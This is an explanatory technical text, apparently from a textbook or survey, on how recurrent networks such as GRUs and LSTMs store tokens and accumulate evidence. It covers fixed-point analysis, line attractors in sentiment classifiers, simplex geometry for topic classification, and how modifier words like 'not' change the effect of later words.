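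### GRUs that store items by magnitude

All these methods look for a quantity along some direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that some GRUs store items differently. The networks read up to nine random tokens and then repeated them, receiving each output as the next input. Small GRUs used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and marked its position by magnitude.

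For example, suppose each token is +1 or −1 and the three positions have weights 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence +, −, + then becomes the single number $1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$. Its sign gives the first token, +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, whose sign gives the second token, and adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, whose sign gives the third. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer before it can read the next.

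The gates gave them the clue. In the 64-unit GRU, all the update gates moved gradually from writing toward copying as the sequence went on, so each new token entered with a smaller weight. In the 1,024-unit GRU, different units switched sharply to copying at different positions, which gave each token its own part of the state. (Their plots use the reversed convention, in which a value near 1 writes.)

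Researchers tested three hypotheses about how the network stores tokens by trying to replace the stored tokens. The first is that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions in the state. The second is that each pair of neighboring tokens has its own subspace. The third is magnitude storage, which they tested by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' learned vectors to the state, scaled by a factor that depended on the position.

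| Units in the GRU | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages are the success rates of the interventions, averaged over five networks. For the 64-unit GRU, only scaling works, and its success rate fell to 21% when the scaling parameters were fixed so that they could not fit the decay. At 1,024 units all three methods work, so scaling's success there doesn't mean that the network stores tokens by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues think that scaling can imitate the larger network's gates closely enough because those gates also close in order.

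A diagnostic classifier can also fail when a network stores information in magnitudes. Neither a linear probe nor a nonlinear one that predicted all the tokens at once could decode the small GRU's state, even though the network repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. A probe that removed one token at a time succeeded. A failed probe may therefore mean the information is present in a form the probe can't decode.

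A network that gives one label at the end has no earlier outputs to help it separate tokens stored at different magnitudes. When Csordás and colleagues trained small GRUs without feeding outputs back, the tokens lay in separate subspaces. Magnitude storage is therefore less likely in an ordinary classifier, but the architecture alone doesn't rule it out, since the same GRU equations produced both kinds of memory.

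## Evidence accumulation in the hidden state

The interventions described so far change one unit, gate or direction at a time. Researchers can also treat the whole network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through space. In a classifier, the point is the hidden state, each word moves it, and the readout divides the space into classes. Researchers look for points where the hidden state would stay if the input stopped, then measure how long the effect of a push away from them lasts.

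### Resting states and their timescales

Write the update of any recurrent network as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. For an LSTM, $h$ here includes the cell state as well. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged when the input stays constant, usually at zero, so that $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. No general formula gives these states. Researchers search for them by minimizing

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2 ,$$

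which is the squared distance the state moves in one step, divided by the number of units $n$. The search changes $h$ and leaves the weights alone. It starts from many states that the network visited while reading real text, so it tends to find resting places near the ones the network uses. Any state with $q$ below a small threshold, such as $10^{-8}$, counts as a fixed point, although it may still be drifting slowly.

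A zero vector can be a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word, although no real word has that vector. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that the average word vector in their networks was very close to zero, and that using the average instead of zero did not change their results.

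Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update. If $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t .$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the same state-to-state matrix that appears in the vanishing gradient problem, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. An eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a direction that the matrix only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. Each such pair is a mode. After $k$ steps a displacement along the mode has changed by $\lambda^k$, which gives it a timescale of

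$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

steps. This is the formula for the memory span of a constant forget gate, but the eigenvalue also covers content that units rewrite through their recurrent weights. If $|\lambda|$ is below 1 the displacement fades, and if it is above 1 the displacement grows. A value very close to 1 means the network retains the displacement for a long time.

Each mode has two vectors. The effect of an input $x$ after $k$ further steps is

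$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\right).$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the input the mode picks up, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it. The two can differ considerably. Take a network of two units with

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.49 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

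Its slow mode has $\lambda = 0.99$, $\ell = (1, 1)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, so it adds the changes to the two units and stores the sum in the first. If a word raises only the second unit by 1, the effect on that unit has almost vanished ten steps later, but the first unit has risen by 0.90. If a word raises the first unit by 1 and lowers the second by 1, it has almost no effect on either unit after ten steps, because the two changes cancel when weighted by $\ell$. A plot of the first unit would still jump at that word, and a reader could easily mistake the jump for a lasting memory.

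### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and update gate RNNs (UGRNNs), which have an update gate but no reset gate. The datasets were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analyzed the network that did best on validation data.

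Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Plots of its individual units looked too complicated to interpret. They then analyzed the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance, while the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. The state started near the middle of this low-dimensional space. Words such as "amazing" moved it toward one end, words such as "horrible" toward the other, and neutral words barely moved it.

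The search found about 500 fixed points along a curve that ran in the same direction as the readout weights. When the researchers started the LSTM in a randomly chosen state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The fixed points therefore approximate a line attractor. In a line attractor, a state off the line returns to it and a state on the line stays where it is, so the position along the line can store a running total.

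The slowest mode had a timescale of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had timescales of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the slowest mode would still retain about 84% of its response to the first word, and the next two would each retain about 17%. Most other modes faded much faster.

The researchers tested how the slowest mode responds to positive, negative and neutral words, which they chose by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier. This kind of classifier adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. The projection $\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector $r_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points. A positive word therefore moves the state along the line toward the positive end, and the state stays at its new position.

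If $\lambda_1$ were exactly 1 and no other mode mattered, the logit near a fixed point would be

$$s \approx s_0 + \sum_t \left(w_y^{\top} r_1\right)\left(\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x_t\right),$$

where $s_0$ is the logit at that point. Each word would add the same amount wherever it appeared, just as in a bag-of-words classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accordingly conclude that, in nearly all cases, the network's main activity is to count positive and negative words. The test accuracies fit this description:

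| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |

The gated networks beat the bag-of-words classifier by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points on Yelp, but on IMDB the bag-of-words classifier beat every recurrent network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks also have some way of handling phrases such as "not bad", because they did a few points better than the bag of words. The table supports that argument only for Yelp.

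The linear approximation is good for one step but becomes poor over a whole review. Its average error after one step was around 10% of the size of the state, but the state moves little at most words, so even a prediction of no movement might do fairly well by this measure. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the real one. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear rule can classify reviews well, but the linearized rule does not follow this LSTM closely enough to reproduce its decisions.

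The line attractor still describes well how the state moves and how long those movements persist. A stronger test of whether the LSTM depends on the line attractor would be to move the state back onto the line after every word and let the network continue. If accuracy held up, whatever the LSTM stores off the line would matter little for the classification.

### Triangles, planes and squares

With more than two classes, a network needs more than one running total. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied how many totals LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs keep and how those totals are arranged.

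The network used two dimensions for three exclusive classes, rather than the three they had expected, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2) give identical probabilities. A network with $N$ exclusive classes therefore needs only $N - 1$ totals. The matching shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

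Aitken and colleagues first tested this with an artificial language that had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The label was the class with the most evidence words. With three classes, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the hidden states, which filled an equilateral triangle, and the readout vectors pointed to its corners. With $N$ classes, for $N$ up to ten, $N - 1$ dimensions accounted for more than 95%.

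Networks trained on news articles behaved similarly. With three topics, their hidden states formed a rougher triangle, in which the word "football" pushed the state toward the Sports corner and most words hardly moved it. As the theory predicts, the linearized network had two slow modes when there were three topics and three when there were four.

| Type of label | Totals to keep | Shape of the fixed points |
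|---|---|---|
| $N$ exclusive topics | $N - 1$ | Simplex |
| Star ratings, 3 or 5 levels | 2 | Plane |
| $N$ independent yes-or-no labels | $N$ | Square, cube or hypercube |

For Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, the hidden states lay mostly in a plane, which held more than 98% of the variance, rather than along a single line from bad to good. One direction in the plane roughly followed how favorable a word was, and the other how intense it was. "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars rather than as no evidence. When Aitken and colleagues built an artificial dataset with only a favorability score, the states formed a bent curve that did not match the real networks. Adding an intensity score reproduced the plane.

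When labels are independent, the network also has to track the overall level of evidence. Networks that tagged comments for admiration and approval, using data balanced across all four label combinations, used two dimensions, whereas two exclusive classes would need only a line. When annoyance was added as a third label, the fixed points were still largely two-dimensional. Aitken and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of comments with several labels, since balanced artificial data produced fixed points arranged in a cube.

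They also predicted the number of dimensions from the dataset alone. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the main independent patterns in a table of numbers. The number of patterns needed to reproduce the table matched the number of dimensions in the trained networks for both topics and star ratings. The match is unusually good support for an explanation of a trained network, because the prediction was calculated without using the network. It also suggests that the shape depends more on the dataset than on the gates.

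Training settings can still change the shape. A stronger penalty on large weights flattened the four-topic tetrahedron into a square. In 26 of 30 runs, Sports sat opposite Business, and in the other four it sat opposite Science and Technology. These were the two pairs of topics whose evidence conflicted most, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.61 between words' effects on the two topics' scores.

On star ratings, increasing the penalty reduced the plane to a line and then removed the slow modes. Networks without slow modes should lose information from the beginning of a review, yet their accuracy remained above chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how. These networks may have relied on the last few words. With a weak penalty, the best networks used extra dimensions and became less accurate when the words were shuffled, so they were using word order as well as counting.

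### Fewer resting points than classes

A voice assistant has to classify each short request by its intent, such as playing music, getting a weather forecast or rating a book. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) analyzed plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs trained on this task. Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with about 2,000 requests each. They had already reported the SNIPS results in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024).

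The simplex theory predicts $N - 1$ dimensions for $N$ classes, or six for seven intents. With 20 hidden units and word vectors of length 10, the GRU and the plain network needed only four dimensions to hold 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The number also varied with the size of the network. The final states still formed seven clear clusters, and each readout vector pointed almost directly at the center of its own cluster. Seven clusters can fit in four dimensions as long as each lies furthest along its own readout vector, so a classifier can use fewer than $N - 1$ dimensions.

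More surprisingly, the search found a few stable fixed points along with saddles, rather than a continuous surface of fixed points. Saddles attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

The 16-unit GRU has three stable points for seven intents, so it cannot have a separate one for each cluster. The readout uses the state as soon as the last word arrives, so the state only has to be in the right region at that moment and doesn't need a stable point there.

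Different thresholds may partly explain the contrast with the earlier surfaces. Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether their fixed points were exact or merely slow. In a GRU trained on three news topics, the slowest states lay near the corners of the triangle. A strict enough threshold would keep only those corners and make a slow surface look like a few separate points. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used the same cutoff of $10^{-8}$ as Maheswaranathan and colleagues but divided the squared distance by 2 instead of by the number of units. For a network with 16 units, this makes the test eight times as strict. Comparing the speed of states that lie between the stable points with the length of a typical request would help settle the question.

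Their second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, and 74% of them have the intent "flight". A GRU with 64 units was 93.7% accurate on the 16 intents they analyzed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for "flight" and zero for "meal", which had only six training examples. The hidden states again occupied fewer dimensions than the theory predicts, nine instead of 15.

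Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two ways the network can fail on a class. The class's final states may not separate from those of other classes, or they may separate but align poorly with the class's readout vector. The intent "flight number", which had an F1 score of 0.40, seems to have failed in the second way. Its states formed a reasonably distinct cluster, but the cosine similarity between the cluster's center and the readout vector was only 0.57, compared with 0.95 for "flight". In such a case, the network could misclassify an input even if its gates worked correctly.

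This distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. "Flight number" had eight test examples and "Quantity" had three. "Quantity" also had an F1 score of only 0.55, despite doing well on both measures.

### How gates make slow modes possible

Plain recurrent networks also formed line attractors on some of the sentiment datasets, so a network does not need gates to accumulate evidence. A line attractor describes the hidden state as a whole, so working out which gates maintain one in a GRU takes a further calculation.

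In a GRU, a fixed point satisfies $h^* = z \odot h^* + (1 - z) \odot \tilde{h}$. Since the update gate $z$ is always below 1, $h^* = \tilde{h}$, so the fixed points depend only on the candidate and the reset gate. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, reach the same conclusion for a continuous-time version of the GRU, in which the update gate changes how fast the hidden state moves but not the arrangement of the fixed points.

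That change of speed can turn a short memory into a long one. Consider a single GRU unit resting at zero, with no bias in its candidate, a reset gate of $r$ and a recurrent weight of $u$. Its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda = z + (1 - z)\,r u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - \lambda = (1 - z)(1 - r u).$$

The first term in $\lambda$ comes from copying the old state and the second from rewriting it.

| Update gate $z$ | Rewriting strength $ru$ | Eigenvalue | Timescale in steps |
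|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 999.5 |

In this example, copying or rewriting alone gives a memory of about ten steps, and the two together give about 100. Reaching 1,000 steps without the gate would require a rewriting strength of 0.999, and a small error in that weight would shorten the memory or make the unit unstable. With an update gate of 0.99, a strength of 0.9 is enough, so gates allow slow modes without such precise recurrent weights.

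The same division works in a full GRU. If we scale the eigenvectors so that $\ell_a^{\top} r_a = 1$, then $\lambda_a = \ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{rec}} r_a$. Copying contributes $\ell_a^{\top}(z \odot r_a)$ to $\lambda_a$, and rewriting contributes the rest. Two GRUs could have the same line attractor and timescale but different contributions from copying and rewriting, so closing their update gates would have different effects.

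*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) derives the eigenvalues for large networks with random weights. Around the zero state of a GRU, they fill a disc in the complex plane centered at $z$ with radius $(1 - z)\,r a$, where $a$ is the scale of the candidate's recurrent weights. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the disc spans 0.25 to 0.75 on the real axis when $z = 0.5$, and 0.985 to 0.995 when $z = 0.99$.

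That makes every mode slow, whereas the trained classifiers had a few slow modes and many fast ones. Different gate values in different units can produce this mixture. A unit whose update gate is saturated near 1 contributes an eigenvalue near 1, while other units can forget quickly. Can and colleagues found that more eigenvalues gathered near 1 as they strengthened the recurrent weights that feed the update gate. The forget gate has the same effect in an LSTM. The networks they studied were untrained, so the theory explains what gates make possible, but a trained classifier may use them differently.

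The theory also gives a reason to expect slow points instead of perfect line attractors. Jordan and colleagues found up to 11 separate fixed points in two-unit GRUs, but no continuous line of them. The closest they found was a "pseudo-line attractor", a limited stretch along which the state moves extremely slowly. This may be good enough for a classifier, because a review also has a limited length.

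Linearizing at a fixed point has a blind spot that matters for gates. The effect of a word on a GRU's next state is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - z_t)\,\frac{\partial \tilde{h}_t}{\partial x_t} + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

At a fixed point, the old state equals the candidate, so the input Jacobian leaves out any effect a word has by opening or closing the update gate. A word can supply new content and open the gate to it at the same time, but a linear approximation omits this combined effect because it is the product of two changes. The LSTM's input and forget gates are independent, so their responses to a word can appear in its input Jacobian.

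### Do all networks find the same solution?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the shared mechanism as nearly universal across architectures and datasets, but their plain network trained on Yelp was an exception because it had an unstable oscillation. Aitken and colleagues found another exception on four news topics, where the UGRNN always seemed to form a square while the LSTM and the GRU formed a tetrahedron.

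Later results make the claim harder to generalize. In the intent-detection networks, the number of dimensions depended on the cell type and the layer sizes. Csordás and colleagues found a clearer case when they trained GRUs to repeat a list of tokens. Changing only the size of the network produced a different solution.

The similarity among sentiment networks may come more from the task than from any general tendency of recurrent networks. A bag-of-words classifier does almost as well as these networks, and word counts predict the shape of the fixed points, so training on such a task strongly favors keeping running totals. Choosing only the best network for each architecture and dataset also makes alternative solutions harder to find. The results support only the narrower claim that networks tend to accumulate evidence along a few slow directions when word counts nearly determine the label.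 Even then, networks with the same slow directions can have different gates.

Analyzing a network's fixed points at zero input can also miss its main behavior. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences that switch unpredictably between different patterns of output. Without input, the hidden state always settled at a single fixed point, which did not reveal the switching. With noise as input, the state circled a closed path and slowed down in regions that corresponded to different outputs. These networks had no gates and did not classify anything, but a heartbeat classifier also receives a changing signal, so its fixed points at zero input may be far from the states it passes through while processing a trace.

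## How one word changes the effect of the next

A running total adds the same amount for a word wherever the word appears, so it cannot handle both "not bad" and "not good". The word "not" would need a positive weight to make "bad" less negative and a negative weight to make "good" less positive.

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) tested whether trained networks get past this limit. They shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, which leaves a running total unchanged. On the shuffled reviews, a GRU trained on normal ones lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy and did about as well as a bag-of-words classifier. The LSTM and the UGRNN lost a similar amount, but shuffling made little difference to a plain recurrent network. The gated networks were therefore using word order, which the line attractor alone can't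 explain.

### The GRU's input Jacobian

The GRU's input Jacobian follows from the product rule, with the old state held fixed. The update gate appears in both terms of the GRU's update, so its derivative appears twice, and collecting the two gives

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - z_t)\,\frac{\partial \tilde{h}_t}{\partial x_t} + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_t},$$

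where

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_t} &= \mathrm{diag}\big(z_t \odot (1 - z_t)\big)\, W_z, \\
\frac{\partial \tilde{h}_t}{\partial x_t} &= \mathrm{diag}(1 - \tilde{h}_t^2)\Big[W_h + U_h\,\mathrm{diag}\big(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1 - r_t)\big)\, W_r\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The old state changes a word's effect most directly through $h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t$, the difference between a unit's previous value and its candidate value. This difference, which can be positive or negative, multiplies the word's effect on the update gate. The old state also helps set the update gate, which controls how much of the candidate enters the new state, and it changes the candidate's response to the word through the reset gate and the slope of the tanh.

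In a plain network, the same derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, W .$$

The old state now matters only through the slope $1 - h_t^2$. This slope lies between 0 and 1, so the old state can weaken a word's effect on a unit but cannot reverse it. The network could still reverse the effect on the class score by weakening the word's effect on the units that lower the score but not on those that raise it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the same limit in terms of the old state: a plain network multiplies that state by the same matrix $U$ whatever word it reads, while gates allow a "richer interaction" between the state and the word.

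A GRU with two units can reverse the effect of "bad". Suppose the logit is the sum of the two units' states, and the gates and candidates depend only on the current word. A neutral word sets both update gates to 0.9 and both candidates to 0. "Bad" sets the first unit's update gate to 0.5 and its candidate to −0.2, and treats the second unit as a neutral word does.

| Old state | Old logit | Logit after a neutral word | Logit after "bad" | Effect of "bad" |
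|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| (−0.8, 0.8), left by "not" | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

After the network reads "not", its state holds a positive and a negative value that cancel in the logit. When it then reads "bad", the gates erase part of the negative value and keep almost all of the positive one, so the logit rises. A word that leaves both gates at 0.9 scales the two values equally, so they still cancel and "not" doesn't change that word's effect.

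Results on temporal XOR suggest that trained networks can rely on the gate term alone. A running total cannot solve this task, because the network has to combine the first and last tokens nonlinearly. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, trained a simplified GRU, the minGRU, whose gates and linear candidates depend only on the current token. With short-dependency sequences in the training data, it reached 100% accuracy in all 25 runs at every length tested. In this network, the first token can change the effect of the last only through $\mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$.

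### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first built a small language with known right answers to see what a modifier does in a trained GRU. Its ordinary words, such as "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", had values from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The GRU read random sequences of 50 words and had to output the running total of the modified values after each word.

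The trained network had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off. The state then stayed off the line for about as long as the modifier applied, which was one word for "extremely" and four for "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the input Jacobian at the displaced state to estimate the effect of the next word, and this linear estimate was about 92% of the full effect on the output.

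The displacement caused by "extremely" faded through a very fast mode of the recurrent Jacobian, and the displacement caused by "not" faded through a pair of oscillating modes. Removing the oscillating pair from the state after "not" eliminated the reversal of "bad", even with three neutral words in between. The input Jacobian determines how the modifier changes the effect of the next word, and the recurrent Jacobian determines how long that change lasts.

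### Finding modifiers in real reviews

For the GRU trained on Yelp, nobody had supplied a list of modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore started the network at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, gave it one word, and measured how far the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}}).$$

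They did this for the 10,000 most common words and measured the size of the change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most words changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. The words above a threshold of 0.1 included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The threshold was arbitrary, though they report that it made little difference to their results. The measure counts every change in the Jacobian, including changes that don't affect the readout, so a high value doesn't by itself show that a word modifies sentiment.

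To see how each candidate affected sentiment, they computed $w_y^{\top}\,\Delta J^{\text{inp}}\, x$ for 100 positive and 100 negative words $x$, chosen by their bag-of-words weights. They call the resulting 200 values a barcode. The barcode for "the" was close to zero. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" did the opposite, with a particularly strong effect on negative words. Contextual decomposition scores the interaction between "not" and one neighboring phrase, while a barcode shows how "not" would affect many words from the same state.

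The network's states after modifier words occupied a small part of the state space. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected these states, removed the direction of the line attractor and applied principal component analysis. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. Within the plane they define, the states after negators lay on one side and those after intensifiers on the other. These states had been hard to spot because the plane lies outside the two largest components of the network's ordinary activity, which researchers usually plot.

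The two components differed mainly in speed, and displacements along them had average timescales of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. The effect of "stars" depended strongly on the faster component and hardly at all on the slower one, and "zero" and "five" moved the state only along the faster one. That suits phrases such as "zero stars", where the number has to affect only the next word.

A typical modifier's effect seems to fade within about ten tokens, though Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that it lasts for tens of tokens. At the average timescales, 2% of a displacement along the faster component and 10% along the slower one would remain after ten tokens. In their plots of single modifiers, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 steps.

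### Removing the modifier directions

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the GRU uses the plane with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other, or whether the plane is only a by-product of the computation. After every word, they removed the state's component in the modifier subspace, using three dimensions instead of two for this test, and let the GRU continue. In "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it", the negations stopped working, but "awesome" and "like" still counted as positive. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the words were shuffled. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference.

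This is good evidence that the GRU needs these directions to use word order. The effect is specific, because the running total still worked after the intervention. The experiment does not identify which gates are involved. The intervention may also have put the network in states it would never reach by itself, although the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

The LSTM had a similar modifier subspace, with similar barcodes for "not" and "extremely". The plain network had no clear modifier subspace, and its response to "awesome" barely changed after "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that plain networks have the capacity for these context effects but are hard to train to produce them, since the same mechanism can in theory work without gates. The plain network's derivative is consistent with that view because the slope of the tanh allows context effects, but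 only by weakening units' responses to input.

### Words at the start and end of a review

The modifier subspace also explained why training had set the GRU's initial state far from the line attractor. The state's barcode looked like that of "extremely", so the network gave extra weight to the first few words of every review, before it had read any modifier.

When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the initial state's component in the two-dimensional modifier subspace, accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23 points on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing its component in a random plane had no effect. The emphasis on opening words therefore has a real but small effect on accuracy, compared with the loss of about 4 points when the network can't use modifiers at all.

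Words at the end of a review also counted for more, through a different mechanism. A word such as "awful" moved the logit a long way at first, but part of this effect faded over about 50 tokens. Two modes with timescales of about 7 and 20 tokens produced most of the temporary part. Words near the end still had most of it when the readout used the state. A purely linear network with fading modes would also favor recent words, so this emphasis doesn't require one word to change how the network processes another.

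Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review gave the temporary effects time to fade. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or 1,000 reviews. The test result alone would be weak evidence that a review's ending matters, but the training result supports the same conclusion.

### A bilinear approximation

If a few directions account for the modifiers, a short formula should be able to predict how the input Jacobian changes. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted

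$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\big[(h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^{\top} m_p\big] A_p .$$

The bracket is a single number, the distance the state has moved along the direction $m_p$. The matrix $A_p$ describes how the effect of every word changes for each unit of that distance. As the state returns to the line, the bracket shrinks and the change in the words' effects fades. The approximation is bilinear because the added effect on the next state is proportional to both the displacement and the new input.

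Across the modifier words, one term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. These figures come from the same words used to fit the formula, so they measure how compact the pattern is more than how well the formula predicts new modifiers.

The GRU's equations make a bilinear form plausible. If the gates and candidate are held fixed, the term $\mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)\,\partial z_t/\partial x_t$ is proportional to each unit's displacement. But changes in the gates and in the tanh's slope also contribute to $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$, and the fit combines all of these contributions.

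### Rebuilding the classifier without the network

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then used the same ideas to improve a bag-of-words classifier. Let $\beta(x_t)$ be a word's ordinary weight. Each earlier modifier $m$, at a distance of $d$ words, adds a term that fades with distance:

$$s = b + \sum_t \Big[\beta(x_t) + \sum_{m} \alpha_m\, e^{-d/\tau_m}\, \beta'(x_t)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the modifier's strength and $\tau_m$ its timescale. In the simplest version, $\beta'$ equals $\beta$, so a modifier only rescales or reverses the effect of the next words. If "bad" has a weight of −1 and "not" has $\alpha = -2$ and $\tau = 4.3$, then "bad" contributes 0.59 directly after "not" but −0.80 ten words later. In the stronger versions, $\beta'$ is a separate set of learned weights, so "not" can affect "bad" and "awful" differently. The formula shows one such set for simplicity, but the paper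 allows three to match the bilinear approximation. Similar terms can give more weight to words at the start and end of the review.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end, ordinary weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With start and end, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, ordinary weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
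| With modifiers, start and end, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the full version recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words. The version with ordinary weights recovers about half, using only a strength and a timescale for each of 400 modifiers. Adding emphasis on the start and end to the model with separate modifier weights gains another 0.23 points. This is close to the combined 0.22 points that the GRU lost when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the same emphasis from it.

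The rebuilt classifier is stronger evidence than a plot of the modifier subspace. Principal component analysis finds a plane of greatest variance in any set of states, and a reader can see a pattern there that has little to do with the network's answer. The rebuilt classifier uses only the mechanisms in the explanation, so its accuracy would have stayed near 93.57% if they had missed most of what word order adds. The perturbations also show that the GRU itself loses the advantage it gets from word order without the modifier directions.

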